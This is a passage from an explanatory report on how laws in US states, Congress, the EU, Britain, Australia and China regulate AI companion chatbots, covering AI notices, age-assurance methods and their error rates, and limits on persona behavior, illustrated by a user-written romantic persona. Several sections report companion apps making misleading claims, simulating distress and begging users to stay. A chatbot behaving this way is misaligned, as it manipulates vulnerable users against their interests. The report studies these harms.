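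There is some evidence of this kind of pain. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyzes posts by Character.AI users and classifies 4,432 of them, about a fifth, as describing emotional attachment. Some users found it painful and disillusioning that the chatbot was artificial. But the posts don't show that notices caused this. Users might have thought about the chatbot being artificial unprompted, or when a character forgot their name.

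*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, makes nearly the opposite recommendation. It also casts doubt on whether a single notice prevents attachment, but suggests ongoing disclosure, including reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, and limits on the interaction itself. A reminder is most relevant during those exchanges, but it could also hurt most then. If Daniel's author says that she can't face tomorrow, a notice that nobody is there could be cruel, but a referral to a person who can help could be useful.

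Neither position includes an effect size, so we can't tell how many people reminders help or harm. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which phrasing works best. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that knowing the facts doesn't prevent attachment, but the trial didn't vary reminders, so it can't show whether repeating the facts at the right moment would have helped.

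Operators could test fairly cheaply whether notices affect adults' use of companions and dependence on them. They could give some adults only the notices the law requires and others more frequent or differently worded ones, then compare the two groups after a few months. A company that does the minimum in each state could also make a rougher comparison of changes in use of the same app in New York, which has required repeated notices for adults since November 2025, and California, which hasn't.

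For someone who wrote her own companion, the suggestion to take a break is the more promising part of California's reminder for minors, because she may have lost track of how long she has been talking. California doesn't require operators to suggest breaks to adults.

### What the author doesn't know

She knows Daniel is an AI, but she knows much less about the service that runs him. In a notice, the company could tell her what it stores, how it makes money from her and whether it plans to replace the model. Existing law requires companies to disclose some of this, mostly outside the chat.

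The law covers stored data best. EU data protection law makes companies tell people what they collect and why, and the European Commission confirms that an AI disclosure doesn't replace that notice. California's general privacy law requires larger businesses to give a similar one. Companies usually put this information in a privacy policy.

EU consumer law bans misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and requires traders to describe them before a customer is bound by a contract. The Commission says a companion subscription's main characteristics may include the fact that it runs on AI, even where that is obvious. So these rules most clearly require the company to tell her, again, that Daniel is an AI, but they don't plainly require it to say that it earns more if she stays longer.

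The ban on misleading claims could still help her. Rauh and colleagues counted seven dark patterns in companion apps that involved false information and 18 that were misleading. Linky, Nomi and Replika all made misleading claims about what their characters could do, such as having "infinite" memory. All five apps delayed or obscured information about which features cost money. An author who has written "You remember what I tell you" would benefit more from an accurate description of the memory feature than from another reminder that Daniel isn't human.

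Oregon's law comes close to requiring honesty about such things inside the conversation. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data, including when a user asks. But Mayer Brown lists this among the duties toward known or suspected minors, so an adult who asks Daniel whether he will remember her next year may not be covered.

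Warnings about a new model are rarer. SB 243, Washington's act and New York's section on notices don't require them. In the EU, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires traders to tell consumers in advance about changes that noticeably worsen their access to a digital service or their use of it. It is debatable whether a colder Daniel counts as a worse service.

The US companion laws do require one disclosure that could tell her something new about how Daniel will behave. Operators in California must publish details of their *crisis protocol*, the procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Washington will require these details too, along with the number of referrals made in the previous year, both in the app and on the operator's website. From the details she could learn why Daniel dropped his dry manner when she typed that she had had enough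 of all of it, and what the company's software might do if she typed it again. In California she would have to look for them on the operator's website, because the law doesn't require them to appear in the app.

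## How can a service establish that a user is an adult?

Many duties in companion laws apply only when the user is under 18, or are stricter in that case, so operators need a way to tell minors from adults. *Age assurance* is any method of doing this, from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport. No method is certain, and the ones that are harder to fool usually require more from adults, who also have to prove their age.

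### Five kinds of evidence

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | The age the user claims | Children lie |
| Estimation from behavior | Account history, hours of use, topics, writing style | A likely age group | Role-play, shared accounts, adults with teenage habits |
| Estimation from a face | A selfie or short video | An estimated age in years | Large errors near 18; someone else's face |
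| Document check | A photo of an ID, usually with a selfie | A date of birth | Borrowed or forged IDs; adults without one; leaks |
| Anonymous credential | A signed proof stored on a phone | "Over 18", and nothing else | A borrowed phone; adults who can't get a credential |

Self-declaration does not reliably establish that a user is an adult, because a 15-year-old has an obvious reason to claim to be 18. An operator can usually believe a user who admits to being a minor, since adults have little reason to claim to be minors.

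A company can estimate users' ages from their behavior by training a classifier on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows, then running it on all other accounts. Users don't have to do anything. Romantic role-play makes age harder to estimate, because a 16-year-old can write as an adult character, and a grown woman's scenes with her AI companion might resemble a teenager's fan fiction.

A document check is more reliable when it is done, but it doesn't stop a child from using a parent's account later. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Germany addresses this problem for pornography by requiring providers to identify their users and also authenticate them each time they return.

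An anonymous credential separates the party that checks a user's identity from the service that needs to know her age. A bank or government office checks her documents once and puts a digitally signed statement on her phone. When OpenAI asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid statement that she is over 18, without revealing her name or birth date. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn where she used the credential. But a teenager who can unlock her phone may be able to use it.

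### Face scans near the age of 18

The best public data on error rates is for estimating age from a face. The US standards institute NIST tests algorithms that companies submit, using photos from visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos, the algorithms' average errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

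With errors that large, a cutoff at exactly 18 would let many 17-year-olds through. Operators can add a margin with a rule called Challenge-25, under which people who look 25 or older pass and everyone else has to provide other proof of age. Under this rule, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, and the worst passed 52%. For 14-year-olds, the range was 0.1% to 25%. Raising the threshold to 28 reduced the range for 17-year-olds to between 0.5% and 26%.

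This margin also sends some adults to a second check. Under Challenge-25, between 3.6% and 14.4% of adults aged 18 to 71 were challenged, depending on the algorithm. The algorithm that challenged the fewest adults also passed 37% of 17-year-olds, so its low rate came mainly from overestimating people's ages. The one that passed only 1.9% of 17-year-olds challenged 14% of adults, and 19% with the threshold at 28. Hanaoka and colleagues gave every year of age equal weight, so a service with mostly young users would challenge a larger share of its adults. A 45-year-old woman would probably pass on her first try, but even a perfect algorithm would challenge every 20-year-old because they are under 25.

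Errors also differ by sex and birthplace. One algorithm from the company Yoti passed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 5.6% of girls. One from Innovatrics passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 1.4% of those born in East Asia. An operator that chose an algorithm by its average error could leave some groups of girls much less protected than others.

Age estimation algorithms have continued to improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* puts the lowest Challenge-25 error at 1.7% in May 2026, though it doesn't specify which ages this covers. These figures don't measure how easily a determined teenager could fool the technology, because NIST doesn't test it against makeup, disguises or pictures of other people.

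### Twenty-one million accounts

Suppose a chatbot service has 21 million accounts, minors hold 10% of them, and the operator's behavior-based age estimator is right 95% of the time for both minors and adults. The 95% is an assumption, and NIST's program tests only face-based estimators.

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2,100,000 | 18,900,000 | 21,000,000 |
| Flagged as minors | 1,995,000 | 945,000 | 2,940,000 |
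| Treated as adults | 105,000 | 17,955,000 | 18,060,000 |

The estimator misses 105,000 minors and flags 945,000 adults, who make up about a third of everyone flagged. The general formula is:

share of flagged accounts held by adults = (1 − *m*)*f* / [(1 − *m*)*f* + *md*]

Here *m* is the share of accounts held by minors, *f* is the share of adults wrongly flagged and *d* is the share of minors correctly flagged. The result depends heavily on *m*. If minors held only 2% of the accounts, the same estimator would flag about 1.03 million adults and 399,000 minors, so 72% of those flagged would be adults. If a service keeps children out, most of the users it challenges will therefore be adults.

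The operator could offer everyone it flagged a face scan with a Challenge-25 rule. If all 1,995,000 flagged minors were 17 and took the scan, NIST's best algorithm from August 2025 would wrongly pass about 38,000 of them, and the worst would pass more than a million. The operator would not scan the 105,000 minors whom the estimator had missed.

### What makes an operator check

State laws differ most in how they treat an operator that never asks.

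| Trigger | Law | What an operator can do without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | California SB 243, for its extra protections for minors | Treat users as adults until it learns otherwise |
| Knowledge or reason to know | Most of the state companion laws | The same, unless there are signs that a user is a minor |
| Duty to estimate | Colorado, from January 2027 | Nothing; it must estimate the age of account holders |
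| Duty to check before some features | Georgia, from July 2027 | Offer features that don't risk sexually explicit content |
| No check, no feature | New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Offer a chatbot without the restricted features |

If a law applies only when operators have actual knowledge that a user is a minor, they have an incentive not to check. A reason-to-know rule, which Tobey and colleagues found in most of the 12 state laws, weakens that incentive. If a user tells her AI companion, Daniel, about her tenth-grade chemistry test, the operator can't easily claim it had no reason to think she was a minor. But the rule may not require the operator to search for such remarks.

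Colorado requires operators to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account, using what the Colorado General Assembly's summary calls "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods." Because the duty is to make a reasonable attempt, an operator that estimates age from behavior could comply and still miss some minors. According to the General Assembly's fiscal note, an estimated age range is enough.

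Georgia's duty is narrower. The caption of the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* mentions age verification only "in certain circumstances". PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540*, a legislative tracker's summary, describes these as access to features that may generate sexually explicit content, so a companion without such features wouldn't require a check. Operators must match the check to the feature's risk and can't sell the data collected or use it for anything else. They can generally keep it for no more than 24 hours, unless another law specifies a longer period.

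In New York, an operator can provide any of the law's 12 restricted features, which include simulating a personal relationship, only if the user isn't a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The New York State Senate's text defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18. Without the second condition, an operator could comply by not finding out users' ages.

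### Section 1804 in New York

Section 1804 sets default rules for age checks, which apply wherever the attorney general's regulations aren't yet in effect. A method must offer reasonable protection against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable. Operators can rely on self-declaration only when users say they are minors.

Operators must also give users a choice of at least two methods. LaCasse's phrase "by employing multiple age assurance methods" could suggest that each user must pass several checks, but the text doesn't require that. At least one method must either work without a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. An operator could therefore comply by offering a document check and a face scan, neither of which is anonymous. An anonymous credential would also qualify, but New York doesn't require operators to offer one.

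The rules on data are stricter. Operators can't use information collected to determine age for any other purpose, and they must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires them to keep it. They can presumably keep the result, or they would have to check users again every time they opened a companion.

The deletion rule probably wouldn't cover chats used to estimate a user's age from her behavior, because it applies only to information "collected for the purpose" of determining age. If OpenAI estimated her age from two years of chats with Daniel, it would be using information it had collected to run the service. An operator could therefore avoid collecting new documents but still analyze a user's most private conversations. The attorney general could close this gap by regulation.

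### Character.AI and OpenAI

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from chats, and it limited their chats to two hours a day until the ban took effect the next month. It checked users' ages with its own model and outside services such as Persona. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

OpenAI gives minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. In January 2026, it began predicting users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and the age they gave. When it is unsure, it applies the teenage settings. Adults whom it misclassifies can restore full access by verifying their age through Persona, for example with a selfie.

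This default protects minors when the system's age prediction is uncertain, but not when it classifies them as adults with high confidence. An adult who has spent a year building Daniel could also lose the companion's romantic side because of a wrong prediction, until she proves her age. Even a correct prediction helps only if the restricted version works, and Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's teen version put that in doubt.

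### Britain, Australia and the EU

Lueks and colleagues explain that the UK's Online Safety Act requires services that publish or allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, and that ticking a box doesn't count. Accepted methods include face estimation, credit card checks and digital identity wallets. However, the act as passed in 2023 excludes text-only pornography, so a written love scene with Daniel wouldn't trigger this duty, although a generated nude picture of him could.

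In Britain, which rules apply also depends on how the user builds Daniel. In November 2024, the regulator Ofcom said that a site where people create chatbots for others to use is a user-to-user service. If children are likely to use such a site, its operator must assess the risks to them and take proportionate measures, which can include age checks. Creating a private Daniel in ChatGPT's settings doesn't make ChatGPT a user-to-user service, because Daniel isn't shared with anyone.

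Australia regulates AI companion chatbots more directly, through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 and that have applied to them since March 2026. These codes are separate from the country's minimum age of 16 for social media, in force since December 10, 2025. They require operators to use age assurance to keep children away from sexually explicit and other harmful material, such as content that encourages self-harm. Like Georgia's legislators, the Australian regulator focuses on particular content rather than the relationship itself.

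EU law recommends age checks for online platforms in high-risk cases but doesn't generally require them. Lueks and colleagues list five criteria for these checks from the European Commission's guidelines: accuracy, reliability, robustness against circumvention, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. If two methods are similarly effective, a platform has to choose the less intrusive one, which would favor anonymous credentials over copies of passports.

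### The GUARD Act

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley wants to ban AI companions for minors. His bill originally defined them by their design or marketing, but the substitute text he drafted for the Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) defines them by their behavior. Under the substitute, an AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing persistent affection, engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or presenting a persistent persona as a fictional character, social entity or sentient being.

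Daniel meets this definition whoever wrote him. ChatGPT might meet it without him, if it responds warmly to someone describing a divorce.

The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. If ChatGPT as a whole counted as a companion, OpenAI would have to freeze all its accounts. If only accounts with a romantic persona counted, OpenAI would first have to identify them. It might prefer to block romantic personas for every user whose age it hadn't verified.

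Under Hawley's text, companies could accept government IDs, age information from a bank, app store or operating system, or any other commercially reasonable method. They couldn't rely on a birth date the user typed in, and they would have to repeat the checks periodically. Parents couldn't consent on a child's behalf. Companies could hire an outside firm to do the checks but would remain liable, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The text protects privacy less than New York's law does, since companies could keep age data for as long as they reasonably needed it for compliance and wouldn't have to offer an alternative to ID.

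The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The bill has not become law. In August, another Senate committee approved four child safety bills. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they were likely to clash with a package the House had already passed. One of the four bills, the CHATBOT Act, would give parents controls over their children's chatbot use.

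Some senators hope to pass online safety measures in the annual defense bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) identifies one such measure in the Senate's draft, but it concerns lawsuits by victims of child sexual abuse rather than chatbots. If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

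### The privacy objection

Critics of age checks focus more on how the checks affect people's rights, access and privacy than on their accuracy. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a research review, found that 61% of publications discussed problems with rights and access, 54% with privacy and 52% with circumvention, compared with 29% for accuracy and fairness. These percentages measure how often researchers discuss each problem, not how serious it is.

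Privacy matters especially for romantic companions, because a document check can connect a legal name to sexual conversations. In October 2025, the chat service Discord reported that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals. In *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) calls the four Senate bills "censorious and privacy invasive".

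Operators can address much of the privacy objection to age checks by deleting the evidence of a user's age, as New York requires, or by accepting an anonymous credential so that they never receive it. This works for adults who have documents and a suitable phone, but it doesn't help people without them. Users also can't easily confirm that a company has deleted anything.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a system that doesn't check anyone's age. Parents would set a "child flag" once on a child's device, and the operating system would pass it to apps, which would have to block age-restricted content. Adults would not have to give up any data. But the flag is optional, and apps would treat a teenager whose parents haven't set it as an adult, so it would protect that teenager no better than self-declaration.

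### The free-speech objection

In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The justices held, by six votes to three, that a state can require proof of age to keep such material from children. The majority considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, under which Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

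*Paxton* gives the most support to Georgia's check, which, like the law in that case, concerns sexual content. New York's law and the GUARD Act cover much more, including a companion like Daniel who never goes further than calling someone "love". In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have free-speech rights. A challenger could argue that a nonsexual fictional boyfriend is closer to a video game than to pornography.

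States could reply that they are regulating a product that fosters attachment, not the ideas it expresses, and that a companion, unlike a game, can remember a child's problems and ask about them the next day. The distinction is reasonable, but a state would need evidence of harm to minors, and Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots recruited only adults. Whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech is also in dispute.

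User-built personas also complicate age checks because the user writes the character herself, as Daniel's creator did. She can write his description without proving her age, but New York requires proof before a company's chatbot can play him as her partner. This may be a small burden for an adult if the check takes a minute and leaves no record.

Vagueness is a separate objection. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, asked for a veto of Georgia's bill partly because it considered phrases such as "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" open-ended and subjective. It also raised constitutional concerns and cited rulings from Arkansas, Texas and a federal appeals court. The two Texas rulings came before *Paxton*, so they are weaker support now.

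### No checkpoint on a laptop

A model that runs on a user's own computer has no operator to check the user's age. A 15-year-old who downloads an open model and pastes in a description of a romantic companion can talk to that companion without creating an account. A website that distributes models could ask for proof of age before a download, but it couldn't control copies people had already made.

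The operating system is the most plausible place for a check. As passed in 2025, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect the user's age at setup and send apps an age bracket, starting in 2027. The law treats an app developer that receives the bracket as knowing the user's age. A chat program from an app store could use this signal to turn off romantic personas for minors without a selfie or any contact with a server. But the signal will be wrong if someone entered a false age at setup, and a teenager who can install an open model can probably also find a chat program that ignores the signal.

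## What may the law forbid a persona to do when the user asks for it?

US companion laws restrict a persona's behavior mainly when the user is a minor, and a minor's request rarely makes the restricted behavior lawful. New York's S9051B is the clearest example, because it lets an operator provide twelve "unsafe" features only to users it has verified are adults. Anyone who writes a romantic partner asks for several of these features.

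### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's text mentions prompting in only two of the twelve.

| Group | Restricted behavior | If the user asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or that it feels human emotions; deceiving minors about being a machine | No exception |
| Relationships | Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; any other simulated companionship that the attorney general identifies | No exception |
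| Opinions and appeals | Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Restricted "prompted or unprompted" |
| Praise | Flattery or sycophancy | No exception |
| Emotional talk | Questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Allowed as a direct response to a prompt |
| Memory | Using personal or health information from more than 12 hours earlier, or from any previous session | No exception |
| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; sexually explicit material | No exception |

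If a 16-year-old pasted Daniel's description into ChatGPT, OpenAI couldn't provide most of the persona. "You are Daniel, 41, a boatbuilder" describes a fictional human, and "my partner of two years" describes a personal relationship. The restriction covers any living character, so it would also rule out a talking fox. If the user asked the chatbot which of two songs it preferred, it could report what critics think but couldn't name a favorite.

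Emotional questions are different. If the teenager writes that she is furious with her sister, the chatbot can respond to her anger, but it can't start the next conversation by asking whether she is still angry. A standing instruction is harder to classify. Someone who has written "ask about it later" in the settings has in a sense solicited the question, but a question asked two days later is hardly a "direct response". Even if it were one, it would rely on personal information from an earlier session, which the memory restriction separately prohibits.

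Ten of the features don't mention prompting. The stronger reading is that a user's request doesn't excuse them, because legislators wrote an exception for direct responses into only one feature, and it would be odd if a child could make sexually explicit output lawful by asking for it. An operator might argue that a request does excuse these ten, since the words "prompted or unprompted" elsewhere would be pointless if requests never mattered.

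The law restricts "design features", and its list includes a feature that produces opinions when prompted. If that counts as the operator's design, then so can the ability to play whatever character a user describes. This weakens another argument the operator could make, that the user designed Daniel.

The wording is vague in places. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports two concerns from the Future of Privacy Forum. First, if a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the reply could be either encouragement or illegal flattery. Second, the restrictions apply "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unexpected reply might bring a penalty. A chatbot that behaved properly 99.9% of the time would still produce 1,000 improper replies in every million.

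Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vagueness raises First Amendment concerns. In a May memo quoted by Bloomberg Government, the Business Council of New York State said the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

Supporters emphasize how many children use companions and how some companions treat them. The governor's office cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used one (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. That is a good reason to restrict emotional appeals but a weaker reason to restrict opinions, since a chatbot that expresses a preference for one song over another isn't obviously exploiting anybody.

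S9051B's twelve restrictions, including the one on promoting suicide, stop applying once the operator has checked that a user is an adult. The bill therefore puts no limit on what a verified adult can ask Daniel to do.

### Twelve hours of memory

The memory restriction removes most of what makes a companion persistent. It bars a chatbot from using anything the user said more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a teenager mentions her parents' divorce at 8 a.m. and stays in the same session, the chatbot can refer to it until 8 p.m. If she closes the chat at 8:10 and opens a new one at 8:15, it can't refer to the divorce unless she brings it up again. Legislators didn't define a session, as Brinsa points out, so an operator can't be sure whether locking a phone ends one.

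This restriction alone wouldn't stop stored instructions from restoring Daniel's trade and dry manner every morning, because "a boatbuilder from Galway" is information about him and not about the user. But he would greet her each day as someone he had never met. The chatbot couldn't use the kind of "memory documents" that Lee and colleagues' interviewees kept, at least where those documents recorded anything personal. After 12 hours, the operator would also have to stop applying a line in the settings such as "I get anxious before exams".

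Governor Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reports, but the law restricts only the use of such information. An operator can store the old chats and probably let the teenager reread them, but the chatbot can't use the sensitive health information in them.

The restriction has no exception for good motives. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the first conversation to warn the child. The chatbot could still tell everyone who asks that the bar contains peanuts, but legislators could have added an exception for safety warnings with little downside.

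It is also uncertain how much the restriction will reduce attachment, since access to earlier chats made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But that trial included only adults, and teenagers may react differently to a companion that asks how their exam went.

### Could the law change before it starts?

The enacted text takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Levy and LaCasse report the same date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1 instead, which its author couldn't reconcile with the text. The Senate's page for the bill also lists an approval memo, in which New York governors sometimes record changes that legislators have agreed to make later. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that governors can seek such changes through "chapter amendments".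 Unless the legislature passes one that changes the date, operators have to comply starting January 1, 2027.

An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A*, referred to compliance by a "chatbot developer" as well as a chatbot operator, but the enacted text refers only to operators. A firm that trains a warm, flattering model and rents it to a companion app therefore seems to have no duties under S9051B unless it also provides the chatbot to users.

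### Capability, effort and audits

An operator in New York breaks the law by providing a restricted feature, but an operator in Connecticut can break the law before its chatbot has done anything wrong. Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut operators can't offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions, and the list is broader than in the other state laws they compared.

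A user's request hardly matters under this test. If an operator can foresee that its chatbot would manipulate a teenager who asked for a possessive partner, offering the chatbot may be unlawful even if no teenager ever asks. But a general language model can produce almost any conversation if someone tries hard enough, so courts will have to decide whether an operator should foresee behavior that only an elaborate trick brings out. They should have less trouble with a plain request such as "be jealous".

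Most of the other states require "reasonable measures" to protect minors. Tobey and colleagues list measures against sexually explicit content, rewards that keep children chatting, and emotional manipulation and dependency, along with tools for parents. Washington's legislators included simulated distress when a minor tries to end a conversation among the things to prevent. An operator that trained and tested its model carefully could comply with this standard even if one teenager got past the training with a coded prompt, but it would struggle to call its measures reasonable if a user could defeat them with one sentence in the settings box.

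This approach is more lenient than New York's, and it requires a regulator to prove more. To show that an operator fell short, the regulator has to establish what a reasonable operator would have done, in an industry with few agreed standards.

California requires both reasonable measures and looking for problems in advance. Its September 2026 law, SB 1119, adds a chapter to the Business and Professions Code, starting at Section 21810, and amends Section 22602, which is part of SB 243, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*.

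Starting July 1, 2027, operators will have to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to a legislative digest on CalMatters. The assessment must cover the chatbot's design, configuration and operation and summarize its test results for each harm the bill lists. Independent auditors will then check whether operators comply. Levy adds that companies must show how they tried to eliminate the risks they found. Children's advocacy groups supported the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature.

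A user who writes a persona probably doesn't "substantially modify" the chatbot, because the operator hasn't released anything new. Replacing the underlying model probably would count as a substantial modification. OpenAI therefore wouldn't have to assess every persona users write, but to learn much about the risks, it would have to test ChatGPT with some user-written partners, since testing only the default manner would miss most of what users build. California's approach can catch a problem before a child encounters it if testers think of the personas children will write.

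### Crisis protocols inside a roleplay

Crisis protocols protect adults too, and a user can't switch them off by writing "you never lecture" into the persona. Tobey and colleagues found that all 12 state laws require them, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. California's SB 243 also requires the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, with no exception for fiction.

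It is hard to tell what the user means. If Daniel's author writes a scene in which her character wants to die, a strict protocol will show her a hotline number even though she is writing a story. If she types "I'm coming to join you tonight, for good", software that searches for words about suicide may miss a real plan. Only someone who had followed the roleplay would know that Daniel doesn't exist, and that joining him may therefore mean suicide.

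Operators have good reason to treat lines in a story as possibly sincere, because an unnecessary referral annoys the writer, but she could die if they miss a suicide plan. They also have good reason to deliver the referral outside the character, since she could take a phone number as part of the scene if Daniel recites it in his own voice. Some operators run screening software that can interrupt without relying on the persona, and its designers can give it the earlier conversation as context.

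SB 243's duty to prevent suicide content also restricts what the persona can say. A literal reading might cover a backstory in which Daniel's brother killed himself. An operator that blocked every mention of suicide would stop users from talking about bereavement, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. A better protocol would block encouragement, instructions and threats but allow a backstory like Daniel's.

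One referral may not be enough for a user who tells a persistent persona about suicidal thoughts every night for a month. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation when the warning signs are repeated or severe. Oregon's operators must use clinical best practices to decide what more the chatbot should do if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring those thoughts, and several states extend the protocols to dangers such as eating disorders or violence toward others.

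Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* compares how the first two states check on operators. California will require annual reports from July 1, 2027, while New York's Article 47 requires none, and its fines help pay for suicide prevention. A count of referrals can show that a protocol is running, but not how many people it missed.

### China's draft rules

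China's draft rules of December 2025 would intervene much more in an adult's relationship with a persona. Operators would have to monitor users for signs of dependence or extreme distress and act on any they found. In some cases where a user seemed likely to harm herself, a human employee would have to take over the conversation. That might save someone whom an automated referral would not, but a stranger could then enter a very private conversation.

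The draft prohibits operators from emotionally manipulating users or making dependence a design goal. It also requires them to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. A user's request for a clingy partner wouldn't exempt the operator from these rules.

China's draft rules did not ban romance with AI for adults, although some press reports have described the rules that way. The draft's provisions on dependence would make little sense if every romantic companion were illegal. For minors, the draft required a guardian's consent to emotional companionship. Regulators can change a draft before adopting it, so an operator would need the final wording to know whether it can offer a romantic persona, especially to minors.

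### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, protects adults as well as children. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to distort a person's behavior, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to make a decision she otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

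Most clinginess does not meet these conditions. A companion that persuades a user to stay another 20 minutes has changed her behavior without doing her significant harm. One that persuades her to stop taking medication, or to borrow money for upgrades, could meet every condition.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has no exception for behavior the user requested. But a user's request is relevant evidence, because someone who wrote a persona's plea herself knows where it comes from and may be better able to resist it. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, but the ban could still cover a lonely user who is also old or poor.

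### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted comparable rules. Gluck and Fryc track its chatbot proposals alongside the states' bills. Like the CHATBOT Act, Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act of September 2025 would give parents a role. It would require their consent before a minor could use a companion and require operators to alert them if the minor expressed suicidal thoughts. The SAFE BOTs Act, which House members introduced in December 2025, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, suggest breaks and provide crisis information.

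As introduced, none of the three bills would stop an adult from creating a possessive partner persona. They also omit New York's restrictions on opinions and memory, so a teenager's chatbot could still have a favorite song.

### Daniel begs her to stay

Suppose the 45-year-old woman who wrote Daniel adds two sentences to his description: "You get jealous when I mention other men. When I say goodnight, beg me to stay." That night she says goodnight, and Daniel begs her to stay. De Freitas and colleagues classed pleas like this as manipulative when companion apps made them, but this user requested them.

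| Rule | What the operator must do about the jealousy and the plea |
|---|---|
| New York S9051B (January 2027) | Nothing if it has checked that she is an adult; otherwise it can't provide them |
| New York Article 47 | Nothing, though it must give AI notices and run a crisis protocol |
| California SB 243 | Nothing, unless the plea involves suicide or self-harm |
| California SB 1119 (2027) | Nothing if it has determined that she is an adult; otherwise give her the protections meant for minors |
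| Connecticut SB 5 (2027) | Nothing for her, but it can't offer minors a companion with a foreseeable capability for the listed harms |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Let him plead, but take reasonable measures to stop him from claiming to be human |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Prevent them if they impair her judgment and are likely to cause significant harm |
| China's draft | Prevent emotional manipulation, let her leave and intervene if she seems dependent |

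The answer under Californian law would change if Daniel threatened to kill himself when she left. That threat is suicide content, so the operator's protocol has to deal with it whatever her age and whatever she wrote. The protocol should detect it even if she never mentions suicide herself.

The harder problem is that she may change her mind. She wrote the instruction on a Sunday afternoon, perhaps for fun, and at midnight on Thursday she types, "Stop, I really do have to sleep." An operator could easily treat the newer message as withdrawing the older request, but none of the US rules in the table plainly requires this for a verified adult. China's draft would, since it requires operators to let users leave. Article 5 would help only if the lost sleep, or its consequences, amounted to significant harm.

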